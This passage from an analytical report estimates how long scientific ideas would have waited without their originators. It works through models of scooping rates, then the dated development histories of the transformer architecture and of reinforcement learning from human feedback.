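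A second patent measure gives a far higher rate. Of 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007, examiners cited about 14 per cent when rejecting a later application as not new. Many of those applications overlapped only partly and succeeded after amendment, so Clancy cuts the figure to at most 8 per cent over a decade, or about 0.8 per cent a year, and is reluctant to rely on it much. Some of the later applicants had probably read the earlier patent and tried to get round it, while other people who might have reinvented something looked it up first and stopped. The two measures differ by a factor of several hundred, mostly because they count different events, so neither is a good guide to how long an invention would have taken to appear without its inventor.

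### From a share to a waiting time

Clancy's way of converting a share into a wait starts from a researcher who drops an idea. If a rival had a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it during the year that the work would have taken, the rival is still there after the researcher gives up. Call the yearly chance *p*, and assume that it stays the same. The chance that nobody has published the idea after *T* years is

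(1 − p)^T

The mean wait is 1 ÷ *p* years. The median wait, by which half of such ideas would have appeared, is ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), where ln is the natural logarithm. For small *p* this is about 0.69 ÷ *p*. The median is shorter than the mean because a few ideas wait a very long time, which raises the mean.

| Chance of discovery per year | Mean wait | Median wait | Still unfound after 5 years | Still unfound after 20 years |
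|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 693 years | 99.5% | 98% |
| 2% | 50 years | 34 years | 90% | 67% |
| 3% | 33 years | 23 years | 86% | 54% |
| 10% | 10 years | 6.6 years | 59% | 12% |
| 30% | 3.3 years | 1.9 years | 17% | under 0.1% |

At a 2 to 3 per cent risk of being scooped each year, the idea behind an ordinary paper would have a 54 to 67 per cent chance of staying unpublished for 20 years if its originator dropped it. Clancy thinks the real chance is higher, because many projects take more than a year. Spreading the same risk over two years raises the range to 74 to 82 per cent.

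The protein data suggest much shorter waits. A 2.9 per cent risk in two to six months is a yearly risk of about 6 to 16 per cent. The chance that nobody else finds the structure in 20 years then drops to between 3 and 31 per cent. With the 7 per cent figure for first structures, the median wait is about 1.5 to 5 years. Hill and Stein do not make this calculation, and it is rough. It assumes that a rival is as likely to finish in any later month as in the few months around the winner's deposit, and it counts a related protein as the same discovery.

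The first assumption is doubtful because rival discoveries often come close together, as the rediscoveries of Mendel's work did in 1900, so the chance of someone else making a discovery may be higher around the time it is made than later. Clancy points out that the chance could rise over time, because a missed discovery may become easier to make as the field fills in the surrounding knowledge, or fall, because the field may move on and stop looking for it.

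Averaging over unlike ideas also causes errors, as it did in the Poisson model. If one in five ideas has a 10 per cent chance of discovery each year and the rest have a 1 per cent chance, the average is 2.8 per cent. At that rate, 57 per cent of the ideas would still be undiscovered after 20 years, but the true share is 68 per cent. The easy ideas tend to be found early, so the average rate for the remaining ideas falls towards 1 per cent. Using a single average rate therefore makes the expected wait look too short for the typical idea and too long for the most sought-after ones.

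### The rate for a single idea

The histories of the transformer and the other three ideas need the rate for one idea rather than an average. The natural estimate comes from counting rivals. If *k* independent rivals appear within a window of *w* years, the estimated discovery rate is *k/w* a year. Since *k/w* can be more than one, it is an expected number of discoveries per year and no longer a probability. The chance that nobody has found the idea after *T* years becomes

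e^(−kT ÷ w)

with a mean wait of w ÷ k years and a median of 0.69 × w ÷ k.

One rival in one year gives an estimated mean wait of a year and a median of about eight months, but these estimates are very imprecise. If the true mean wait were 39 years, a rival would still appear within the first year about 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were two months, there would usually be about six rivals in a year, but about 2.5 per cent of the time there would be one or none. The 95 per cent interval for the mean wait therefore runs from about two months to about 39 years. So one rival in a year is compatible both with an originator whom others would have replaced almost at once and with one who was a generation ahead.

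More rivals narrow the range quickly, as the table shows for a window of one year.

| Independent rivals in one year | Estimated mean wait | 95% interval for the mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | from about 3 months, with no upper limit |
| 1 | 1 year | 2 months to 39 years |
| 2 | 6 months | under 2 months to 4 years |
| 3 | 4 months | 6 weeks to 19 months |
| 5 | 10 weeks | 1 month to 7 months |

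Every entry scales in proportion to the length of the window. The step from one rival to two matters most, because it lowers the upper end from 39 years to four. But the rivals have to be independent of one another as well as of the originator. Two groups that built on the same preprint count as at most one piece of evidence, or none if the preprint was the originator's.

Historians more often have a single observed gap than a count over a fixed window. If they measure the gap from the originator's publication to the first rival's appearance, the interval for the mean wait still runs from about a quarter of the gap to about 39 times it. Taking Bell and Gray's gap of a few hours as three gives a mean wait of at most five days, which is absurd. The formula fails here because the two men were not fully independent, and because historians picked the case for its remarkable coincidence, a choice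 that makes waits look too short.

The length of the window also depends on how fast news travels. In structural biology it can take months, and 80 per cent of the biologists Hill and Stein surveyed said they rarely or never circulate findings before journal publication. In machine learning, where researchers share preprints, the window may be only a couple of weeks. If rivals to an AI idea appeared at a rate of one every two years, only about 2 per cent of such ideas would have a rival within a two-week window. The single confirmed pair that *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* found at ICLR is therefore compatible with waits of a few years or less for the conference's typical ideas.

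### Important in prospect, important in retrospect

Some ideas attract more rivals than others, partly because scientists have some sense of which results will matter. Structures involved in races received an average of 26.2 citations over five years, compared with 17.2 for the rest. Hagstrom also found that frequently cited scientists were more likely to have lost a race. But citations accumulate after publication, so these comparisons can't show what anyone knew beforehand.

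Hill and Stein deal with this in *Race to the Bottom* by predicting citations only from things a scientist could have known before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from, and the number of papers already written about it. In their model, researchers invest more in trying to start promising projects, which therefore have more competitors. More than 10 per cent of the structures with the highest predicted citations were in races, compared with less than 6 per cent of those with the lowest. Researchers also finished the most promising structures two to three months faster and with lower technical quality, as one would expect if they feared a rival. In a survey experiment that varied how promising a project looked, researchers expected more competition for the more promising ones.

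Clancy uses this pattern to revise the gloomy first estimate. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered each year, instead of 2 to 3 per cent, the chance that it goes undiscovered for 20 years falls to 12 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is illustrative, not measured. Clancy concludes that science has a good deal of redundancy in its main ideas but not much in the details.

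The argument covers only importance that people can see in advance. Hill and Stein's predictors account for only about 18 per cent of the variation in how papers rank by citations. Working scientists can probably foresee more, because they know things that a database does not record, but much of what makes a paper matter still seems to surprise them. Few people look for an idea whose value becomes clear only after someone has worked it out, so its discovery rate is that of an ordinary paper or lower. Clancy expects the long waits to be for ideas like these.

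Shu and Pan (2023), in *The survival of scientific stylization*, provide some indirect evidence about such ideas. They measured how close each of 58 million papers lay to the five most similar papers from the same field and year. One of the isolated papers was by Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn (1964), on density functional theory, a method for calculating the properties of matter, for which Kohn later won a Nobel Prize. Papers far from their neighbours received about 60 per cent as many citations in their first five years as papers in crowded areas, and they tended to wait longer for recognition. The measure would miss unpublished rivals, so a lack of neighbours doesn't prove that nobody else was working on the same idea. But it is consistent with some of the most important work starting in areas where few others are working.

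Shu and Pan also found that the average distance between neighbouring papers fell by about 30 per cent between the 1960s and the 2010s. This could mean that more researchers now pursue the same questions, which would shorten waits. It could also be a side effect of growth, because a paper's five nearest neighbours tend to be closer when its field publishes more papers.

A protein has one structure to find, so everyone working on it is looking for the same answer, and the design lag and the function lag are nearly the same. Hill and Stein chose the field partly for this reason, and contrast it with economics, where two papers on the same question may use different methods and neither scoops the other. Finding a better way to translate text, or to make a language model follow instructions, is more like answering a question in economics. If many groups work on the problem, the function lag could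 be short because any of their solutions would end it. But if those groups are trying different solutions, only a few people are searching for each design, and its design lag could be many times longer.

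## The transformer: the dated record

In 2016 and 2017, several machine translation teams tried different replacements for the recurrent network because it made training slow. How close any of them came to the transformer depends on what the transformer replaced and how it works.

### Recurrent networks

A neural network for language first turns each word into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. At each word, a recurrent network combines the new vector with its running summary of the earlier words, called the hidden state, and the result is the next hidden state. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, also keeps a separate memory vector. Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, give the standard rule for updating that memory:

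c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × ĉ_t

Here c_(t−1) is the old memory, and ĉ_t is new content that the network computes from the current word and the previous hidden state. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old memory to keep, and the input gate i_t sets how much of the new content to add. Both gates take values between 0 and 1. If one entry in the memory is 0.5, the forget gate is 0.8, the new content is 1 and the input gate is 0.5, the entry becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. Because the network adds to its old memory instead of overwriting it, information can last for many words.

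The LSTM still had to finish word 49 before it could start on word 50, so extra processors helped little within a sentence. Its memory also had a fixed size, however long the sentence was. In the first neural translation systems, an encoder network therefore compressed the whole source sentence into a single vector, from which a decoder network produced the translation.

### Attention and self-attention

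In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (September 2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio guessed that this single vector was the bottleneck. They kept the encoder's vector for every source word and used an operation called attention to combine them. Before producing each output word, their system scored every source vector against the decoder's current state and used the softmax function to convert the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The decoder then received the weighted average of the source vectors.

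They compared systems by BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation overlaps with human ones. With training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8. A network with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words also beat one without attention trained on sentences of up to 50.

Self-attention applies the same operation within one sentence, so that each word's vector becomes a weighted average over all the words in the sentence, itself included. In the transformer, the network multiplies each word's vector by learned tables of numbers to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query of the word it is updating with the key of every word, and the better the match, the more of that word's value goes into the result. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote this as

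Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d_k) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per word. QKᵀ is the table of dot products between every query and every key, where a dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Each key has d_k entries.

Suppose the sentence is "Anna hurt herself", the network is updating "herself", and d_k is 4. The query for "herself" is (2, 1, 0, 0). These numbers are invented, but a real network learns the tables that produce them.

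| Word | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by √4 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 2, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| hurt | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 10) |
| herself | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |

Softmax raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by the total, so Anna's weight is 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or 0.67. The new vector for "herself" is the weighted sum of the values, about (7.9, 2.1), which is closest to Anna's value. Without the division by 2, Anna's weight would have been 0.87. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that long keys would make the unscaled scores so large that softmax would barely respond to small changes, which makes training difficult.

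The network can do this for all three words at once, and it makes no difference whether Anna is two words away or two hundred. The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sentence's length.

### What was new in June 2017

By 2017 most good translation systems used attention, nearly always together with a recurrent network. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent network. They ran eight attention operations, which they called heads, in parallel and followed them with a small network that processes each word separately. The encoder and decoder each had six such layers. Attention ignores word order, so they added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each word's vector to mark its position. They believed their model was the first to rely entirely on self-attention for turning one sequence into another.

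They tested it on two standard translation tasks, where an ensemble means several trained models whose predictions are combined.

| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Training cost, English–German (10¹⁸ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system (2016) | 24.6 | 39.92 | 23 |
| Facebook's convolutional system (2017) | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 |
| Google's mixture-of-experts system (2017) | 26.03 | 40.56 | 20 |
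| Facebook's ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 77 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 |

The German result is stronger than the French one. In German, the base model trained for twelve hours on eight graphics processors, used about a third as much computation as Facebook's single model, and scored two points higher. In French, the base model did worse than all the other systems. The big model, trained for three and a half days, beat every single-model system in French with about a fifth of the computation used by the best of them. But the paper gives the big model's French score as 41.8 in one place and 41.0 in another, and the lower score would put it behind Facebook's ensemble. The computation figures are also estimates, since Vaswani and colleagues multiplied training time by an assumed processor speed.

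### The ingredients and the rivals

In January 2016, Cheng and colleagues at Edinburgh took the next step after Bahdanau and colleagues. They let an LSTM attend to all the earlier words in the sentence it was reading, rather than rely only on its latest hidden state. This cut perplexity, a measure of error, from 115 to 108 on a standard test of next-word prediction. The network still processed one word at a time.

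Five months later, four researchers at Google built a model without a recurrent network for a different task, predicting whether one sentence follows from another (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016, *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*). The model used dot-product attention to match words between the two sentences, and optionally within each sentence. It matched the Edinburgh model's accuracy of 86.3 per cent with about a ninth as many adjustable numbers, and the researchers called the method "trivially parallelizable". One of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, later co-wrote the transformer paper. The model had only one round of attention and classified pairs of sentences, so it could not write a translation. The researchers were also cautious about generalising beyond the task they tested.

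In *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (March 2017), Lin, Feng and colleagues used an LSTM and, on top of it, computed several attention-weighted averages of a sentence in parallel, so that each could pick out a different aspect of its meaning. The transformer's attention heads serve a similar purpose. Lin and colleagues credited another group with proposing the same self-attention mechanism at the same time. So part of the transformer's design was a multiple discovery, although the whole was not.

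Other teams were replacing recurrence with convolution, which computes each word's new vector from a fixed window of neighbouring words and can process all the windows at once. DeepMind researchers had built ByteNet, a convolutional translator, in 2016, and Łukasz Kaiser, another of the transformer's eight authors, had worked on a separate convolutional system.

The strongest rival, *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*, came out in May 2017, a month before the transformer. In it, Gehring, Auli and colleagues at Facebook trained a translator with no recurrent network. It marked word positions with learned vectors and used dot-product attention in every decoder layer. It beat Google's LSTM system on both tasks and translated about ten times as fast. But its attention only linked the decoder to the source sentence. Within a sentence, information passed between words through convolutions,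 and six layers with a five-word window covered only 25 words.

In design, Facebook's system was one substitution away from a transformer. Vaswani and colleagues note that the small network in each of their layers amounts to a pair of convolutions with a window of one word. Someone who widened the attention and narrowed the convolutions would have arrived at much the same model. However, this is easier to see in hindsight, and the Facebook team had good results with convolutions and no obvious reason to give them up.

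No other group is known to have published a translation model built on self-attention alone between June 2016, when Parikh and colleagues showed that attention could work without recurrence, and June 2017. By the same arithmetic used for any count of rivals, a year without one implies a mean wait of at least about three months but sets no upper limit.

### Similar work from June to November 2017

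Four lines of work from these months are often listed beside the transformer because they also compare every item with every other.

Santoro, Raposo and colleagues at DeepMind posted *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (2017) in the same month as the transformer paper. Their relation network applies one small learned function to every pair of objects in a scene, adds up the results and feeds the sum to a second network. On a test of questions about pictures of shapes, it scored 95.5 per cent, against 92.6 for people and 68.5 for the best earlier system. Because of the timing, the team cannot have got the idea from the published transformer paper, although DeepMind and Google had the same parent company and their researchers talked to one another. The relation network came close to the transformer independently, but it was not a second discovery of it. It has no softmax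 weights, so every pair counts equally in the sum, and it produces one vector for the whole set, whereas self-attention updates each item. It also relied on LSTMs to process sentences.

Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues combined convolutions with self-attention in SNAIL, a system that learns new tasks from a few examples. Their preprint, *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner*, dates from July 2017, but they wrote that they had modelled the attention part on Vaswani and colleagues' version, so that part was not independent.

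Petar Veličković and colleagues published graph attention networks in October 2017. These apply self-attention to networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another. Veličković's group cited the transformer when they gave their model several attention heads. In November a group including Kaiming He at Facebook introduced non-local networks, which compare every part of a video with every other part. This group started from an older method for removing noise from photographs, which averages similar patches wherever they occur in the image. But they had read the transformer paper before they published, and noted that its self-attention was a special case of their operation.

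So none of the four is an independent second transformer. This is only weak evidence that the design would have taken long to appear without its originators, because the paper may have stopped anyone else who was close from developing it independently.

### Schmidhuber's precursor

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who developed the LSTM with Sepp Hochreiter, has long argued that he published a kind of transformer in the early 1990s. The claim has a real mathematical basis. Leave out the softmax and the scaling, and attention's output for a query q is the sum, over all the words, of (q · k_i) × v_i, where k_i and v_i are the key and value of word i. Rearranging the terms gives

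output = (v_1k_1ᵀ + v_2k_2ᵀ + …) q = Wq

The part in brackets is a table of numbers, W. The network can build W by adding one product of a value and a key for each word, and then multiply it by any query. In 1991 Schmidhuber presented such a scheme, under the name of fast weights, as an alternative to recurrent networks. One network produced pairs of vectors, and the products of those pairs changed the connections of a second network. In 2021 Schmidhuber, Imanol Schlag and Kazuki Irie showed that transformers without softmax are equivalent to this scheme.

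Schmidhuber therefore has a good claim to the core operation of a simplified transformer, and to part of the motive for it. He did not have softmax weights, a deep stack of layers, or a result that would have persuaded translation researchers to drop their LSTMs. Computers then could not have trained such a system at scale. Vaswani and colleagues cited his work on LSTMs but not on fast weights.

The lag depends more on what other people did with the idea than on who deserves the credit. For about 26 years anyone could have read about the operation, yet nobody turned it into a competitive translator. If we date the discovery to 1991, its uptake lag was about a quarter of a century, and the Google team rediscovered the idea. But fast graphics processors, large collections of translated text and attention-based translation had all arrived only in the last few years of that period, so the discovery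 rate was surely much higher in 2017 than in 1995. The long lag therefore doesn't imply that the transformer would have waited another quarter of a century without the Google team.

### How the team came together

The project began with a plan. Advisor Perspectives (2023) reports that Uszkoreit was exploring attention in 2016 and that, a year later, he and two colleagues discussed over lunch how to use it to make translation more efficient. Google Translate was still poor at some language pairs, and Illia Polosukhin remembered its Chinese to Russian as "terrible". The Japan Times (2023) adds that the experiments took five months and that the researchers didn't realise how important their result was. These recollections date from six years later, but they fit the published record, since Uszkoreit had worked on attention without recurrence in the 2016 paper with Parikh.

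A footnote in the transformer paper describes who did what. Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to test the idea. Ashish Vaswani and Polosukhin built the first models. Noam Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the position representation. Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent "countless long days" on a new software library, which greatly improved the results.

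Shazeer's part seems to have depended most on luck. Wired reported in 2024 that he joined after overhearing colleagues discuss the project as he walked past. Vaswani and colleagues' experiments give some idea of what the project would have lost without him. When they replaced his position pattern with learned positions like Facebook's, the score on their development set fell only from 25.8 to 25.7. Using one attention head instead of eight lowered it by 0.9. The same drop on the final test would have left the base model at about 26.4, still ahead of every earlier single system.

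Luck may have mattered more in whether the first attempts looked promising. Using two layers instead of six lowered the translation score by 2.1 points, and leaving out dropout, a standard guard against memorising the training data, lowered it by 1.2. A team that made several of these choices badly could have ended up with a self-attention model that did no better than an LSTM and reasonably dropped the idea. Perhaps this happened and left no record, since researchers seldom publish such failures.

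Three of the authors had also produced some of the closest earlier work. Uszkoreit had dropped recurrence in 2016, and Kaiser had built convolutional substitutes for it. Shazeer had led the mixture-of-experts system, which held the best single-model score for English–German before the transformer. If the three had spent the year on something else, the rest of the field would still have had their earlier papers, but if they had never worked in the field, others would have started from further back.

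### Estimates of the two lags

No source gives a range for either lag, so the ranges below are this report's estimates. They assume that the eight authors spend 2017 on other projects and never return to the idea or pass it on, while everyone else reads and publishes as they actually did.

The design lag was probably between six months and three years, with one to two years most likely. The same design here means a deep stack of self-attention layers, with no recurrence and no convolutions across words, that performs well on a major language task. The lower end is plausible because many of the pieces were already public and the experiment took only twelve hours on eight processors. The upper end allows for the year in which nobody else tried it successfully, and for a disappointing first attempt. The estimate also depends on the field continuing to look for something better than convolutions.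 If Facebook's success had led most translation researchers to refine convolutional systems, the wait could have been longer than three years.

The function lag depends on which job the substitute has to do. It cannot be longer than the design lag, because the same design would also do that job. For translation, it was probably between two months and a year and a half. The best single-model score for English–German rose from 24.6 in September 2016 to 26.03 in January 2017. At that pace, another system would have reached the transformer's 28.4 around August 2017. Two scores make a very weak trend, and Facebook's system in May scored below the January one, so the range extends much further. The estimate also allows the substitute to take several times as much computation to train.

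For pretraining large language models, the function lag could be anywhere from zero to the three years of the design lag. In February 2018 Matthew Peters and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, released ELMo, a pair of pretrained LSTMs that improved results on six language tasks. So recurrent networks were good enough for the first pretrained models. Estimating how far they would have fallen behind as models grew requires comparisons at equal compute. Gwern has argued that nothing would have taken the transformer's place.

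### The date and the framing

The paper presented the transformer as a translation model. The paper's only other test was working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. The transformer outscored all but one of the earlier systems when trained on a standard set of 40,000 sentences, with very little tuning. Vaswani and colleagues planned to extend it to images, audio and video. They did not mention training a large model on general text and then adapting it.

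In April 2017, OpenAI researchers reported that an LSTM trained on tens of millions of Amazon reviews had learned to track whether a review was positive. In June 2018, a year after the transformer paper, OpenAI released GPT, which applied the same approach to the decoder half of the transformer and was trained on several thousand unpublished books. Google's BERT followed in October, using the encoder half and learning to fill in missing words. Because OpenAI was already pretraining language models before it had the transformer, the 2018 version of GPT would probably have been an LSTM if the transformer had appeared a year or two later.

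OpenAI could build on the design so soon because Google published it and released the training code. If Google had kept it as a trade secret for its translation service, everyone else would have had to wait until another group found it.

The way researchers presented the idea affected what people thought it was for. Santoro and colleagues offered their pairwise comparison as a "plug-and-play module" for existing networks, so a reader could use it and keep the LSTM. Vaswani and colleagues offered a complete architecture and told readers they could do without recurrent networks. If the same operation had first appeared as an add-on for answering questions about pictures, researchers might have spent some time attaching it to LSTMs before anyone tried it alone.

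The transformer's decoder produces text one word at a time. Vaswani and colleagues listed making generation less sequential among their research goals, but GPT later adopted the decoder and kept its word-by-word generation.

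## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: the dated record

GPT and its successors continue text, and a good continuation is often not what a user wants. A pretrained model may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. RLHF became the usual way to turn such a model into an assistant. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all published versions within a few months of each other in 2022, but this is weak evidence of independent discovery because many of the people behind them had worked together. Some of the closest independent work came from small university groups that wanted better translations and summaries.

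### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the policy, by trial and error. The policy tries something, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that get higher rewards. In a computer game, the score can serve as the reward. No formula reliably scores how helpful an answer is or how good a summary is, so in RLHF researchers estimate the reward from people's judgements.

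In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied this method to summarization. They started with a language model they had fine-tuned on summaries written by people, and asked people to choose between pairs of summaries of the same text. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then trained the language model to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly.

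The reward model gives each output a score *r*. The probability that a person prefers output A to output B is assumed to be

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) ÷ (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this formula in 1952. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, and equal scores give 50 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, which is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice.

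Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue. Answer A is long and full of jargon, and answer B is short and clear. A reward model that has seen few comparisons gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, so it predicts that people will prefer A with probability 2.72 ÷ 3.72, or 73 per cent. A person picks B, so the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.3. It would have been 0.3 if the person had picked A. Training lowers A's score and raises B's. One step might move them to 0.63 and 0.37, which cuts the predicted probability for A to 56 per cent. Because the step changes the whole network, it probably also lowers the scores of other answers full of jargon.

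After thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has rated. But it is reliable only for text similar to what people judged, and a language model that pursues the score without limit may end up writing strange text that happens to score well. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

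R = r − β × ln(π ÷ ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, ρ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the scores for the two answers about the sky are −0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, the original model wrote A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, and β is 1. Without the penalty, training would push B to 100 per cent. With the penalty, the model does best by writing B about 65 per cent of the time. Both answers then earn the same penalised reward, 0.32, so shifting further would not raise the average.

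### Learning from people before 2017

Most of these parts were old by 2017. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, in which a person watches a program act and signals approval or disapproval. The program learns to predict these signals and picks the action with the highest predicted approval. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) cites both Knox and Stone's work and the 2017 paper on deep networks as examples of learning a reward function from human feedback and training a system on it.

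Soon after, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag worked on learning a robot's behaviour from an expert's preferences. Their *APRIL* (2012) added a way to choose which comparisons to ask the expert for, so that fewer were needed. By then, Johannes Fürnkranz of the Technical University of Darmstadt had also published a method for reinforcement learning from preferences.

These systems handled small problems. A reinforcement learner may need millions of attempts, too many for people to watch. Ziegler and colleagues wrote in 2019 that learning rewards from people had a long history but had only recently been used with modern deep learning, and only in fairly simple simulated worlds.

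### The 2017 paper and the language prototype that failed

In June 2017, the month of the transformer paper, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) reduced the amount of human feedback needed to train agents in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. Their agents learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots without seeing the true reward, using people's comparisons of pairs of short clips of the agents' behaviour. The agents needed feedback on less than 1 per cent of their interactions with the environment, and they learned some complex new behaviours from about an hour of a person's time.

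In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano described the background to the approach, which he had first posted about in 2015. By his account, most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, and many AI safety researchers agreed. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered using artificial feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing.

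Several people had the idea, but few thought it worth pursuing. This matters for the lag because such an idea has a low discovery rate even if its parts have been public for years.

Christiano wanted to apply the method to language from the start. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who later led the work on GPT, helped him build a prototype on LSTM language models, which transformers later replaced. It did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano then planned to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and, by the end of that year, to have a prototype of a more ambitious scheme in which AI systems would help people judge harder tasks. He later said both timelines were about 2.5 times too optimistic. Ziegler and colleagues' paper on the language version came out in September 2019, about 27 months after mid-2017 instead of the planned 12 or fewer, which roughly matches his estimate.

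The delay occurred even though the people doing the work already had the method, the money and a plan. They spent part of it building infrastructure for large language models while colleagues were still developing GPT-2. If the transformer had arrived a year or two later, Christiano's group might have spent that time working with LSTMs that were too weak, and the language version of RLHF would probably have been late as well.

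### Translation, summaries and conversation, 2018–2019

Several university groups were training language systems on human feedback in these years. Stefan Riezler's group at Heidelberg had been training translation systems on simulated feedback since 2016. The group then tried real feedback from an online shop, using 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale for about 70,000 translated product titles. The system learned nothing useful from the ratings, and the researchers suspected that they were unreliable.

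Kreutzer and colleagues therefore collected a smaller and more careful set in 2018. Sixteen students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and fourteen others compared the same translations in pairs. Agreement among the students was similarly low on both tasks. After correction for each rater's tendency to score high or low, the ratings trained a better reward model than the comparisons did. Reinforcement learning with that model improved the researchers' translation system by more than one BLEU point. They had applied a learned reward model and a neural policy to language eleven months after the 2017 paper, though with ratings instead of comparisons.

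*APRIL* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018), from Darmstadt, presented a method of summarising news that had the same acronym as Akrour's system. The method asked a user to compare a few summaries, learned a ranking from the answers, and used the ranking as the reward. With 10 comparisons it did about as well as an older method with 100, or better. Most of the users were simulated, and the policy was not yet a neural network. *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, June 2019) added neural reinforcement learning and further tests with real users.

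At MIT, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) rejected explicit feedback in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, arguing that asking people to press a button does not scale. They let people chat with more than 40 dialogue models and computed rewards from signs such as positive sentiment and conversation length. They also penalised the system for drifting from its pretrained version. Ziegler and colleagues credit Natasha Jaques's work for the penalty in their own reward, so one part of RLHF as OpenAI practised it came from outside the company.

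Two groups published much the same combination for summaries in September 2019. Böhm, Gao and colleagues, at Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan University in Israel, started from ratings that other researchers had collected for 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles (*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, 2019). They turned the ratings into pairwise comparisons and fitted a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with human ratings, against about 0.3 for the usual automatic measures, which compare a summary with one written by a person. They then used the reward model to train two summarisers. Five people rated one summariser's output on 30 articles, giving it an average of 2.52 out of 3, compared with 2.27 for the better of two existing systems.

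Ziegler and colleagues worked at a much larger scale. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, asking people to choose the best of four outputs. With 5,000 choices, they taught the model to continue stories in a positive tone, and 88 per cent of the time people preferred its text to the original model's. Summarising articles took 60,000 choices and went less well. The models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and although people preferred the results to summaries written by humans, they liked the article's first three sentences even more. The researchers suspected that some judges used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

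Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI describe the paper by Böhm and colleagues in Darmstadt as concurrent work. The two groups used the same logic but trained very different policies. The Darmstadt group used reinforcement learning only to choose which sentences to keep, and in one of its systems a separate model, trained without reinforcement learning, rewrote them. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model that wrote every word, so its method could be extended to any request a user might type. Both groups relied on pretrained transformers, which had been public for about a year, and this may be why the two papers came so close together.

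### From summaries to assistants

The later steps came faster, and the same people took many of them. In September 2020 Stiennon and colleagues improved the summaries to the point where Christiano thought the method was ready for use in products. Doubts remained outside OpenAI. Two months later, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) pointed out that nobody had evaluated how reliable people's comparisons were in the OpenAI work, and that noise in real feedback could prevent learning completely.

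In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues published *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used RLHF to train GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, to follow a broad range of written instructions, and called the result InstructGPT. A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They continually collected new comparisons and updated their models every week. DeepMind published Sparrow, a dialogue assistant trained with human preferences, in September, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November.

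Counting from the 2017 paper to ChatGPT, the uptake lag was about five and a half years. Counting from TAMER, it was about thirteen.

### Who had worked with whom

Three companies published assistants of this kind within seven months, but their staff had ties to one another, so the timing is weaker evidence of a short design lag than it would normally be. Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind when they co-wrote the 2017 paper, so DeepMind and OpenAI shared the method from the beginning. A 2018 paper on Atari games continued the collaboration, and its authors included Leike, Legg, Amodei and Geoffrey Irving.

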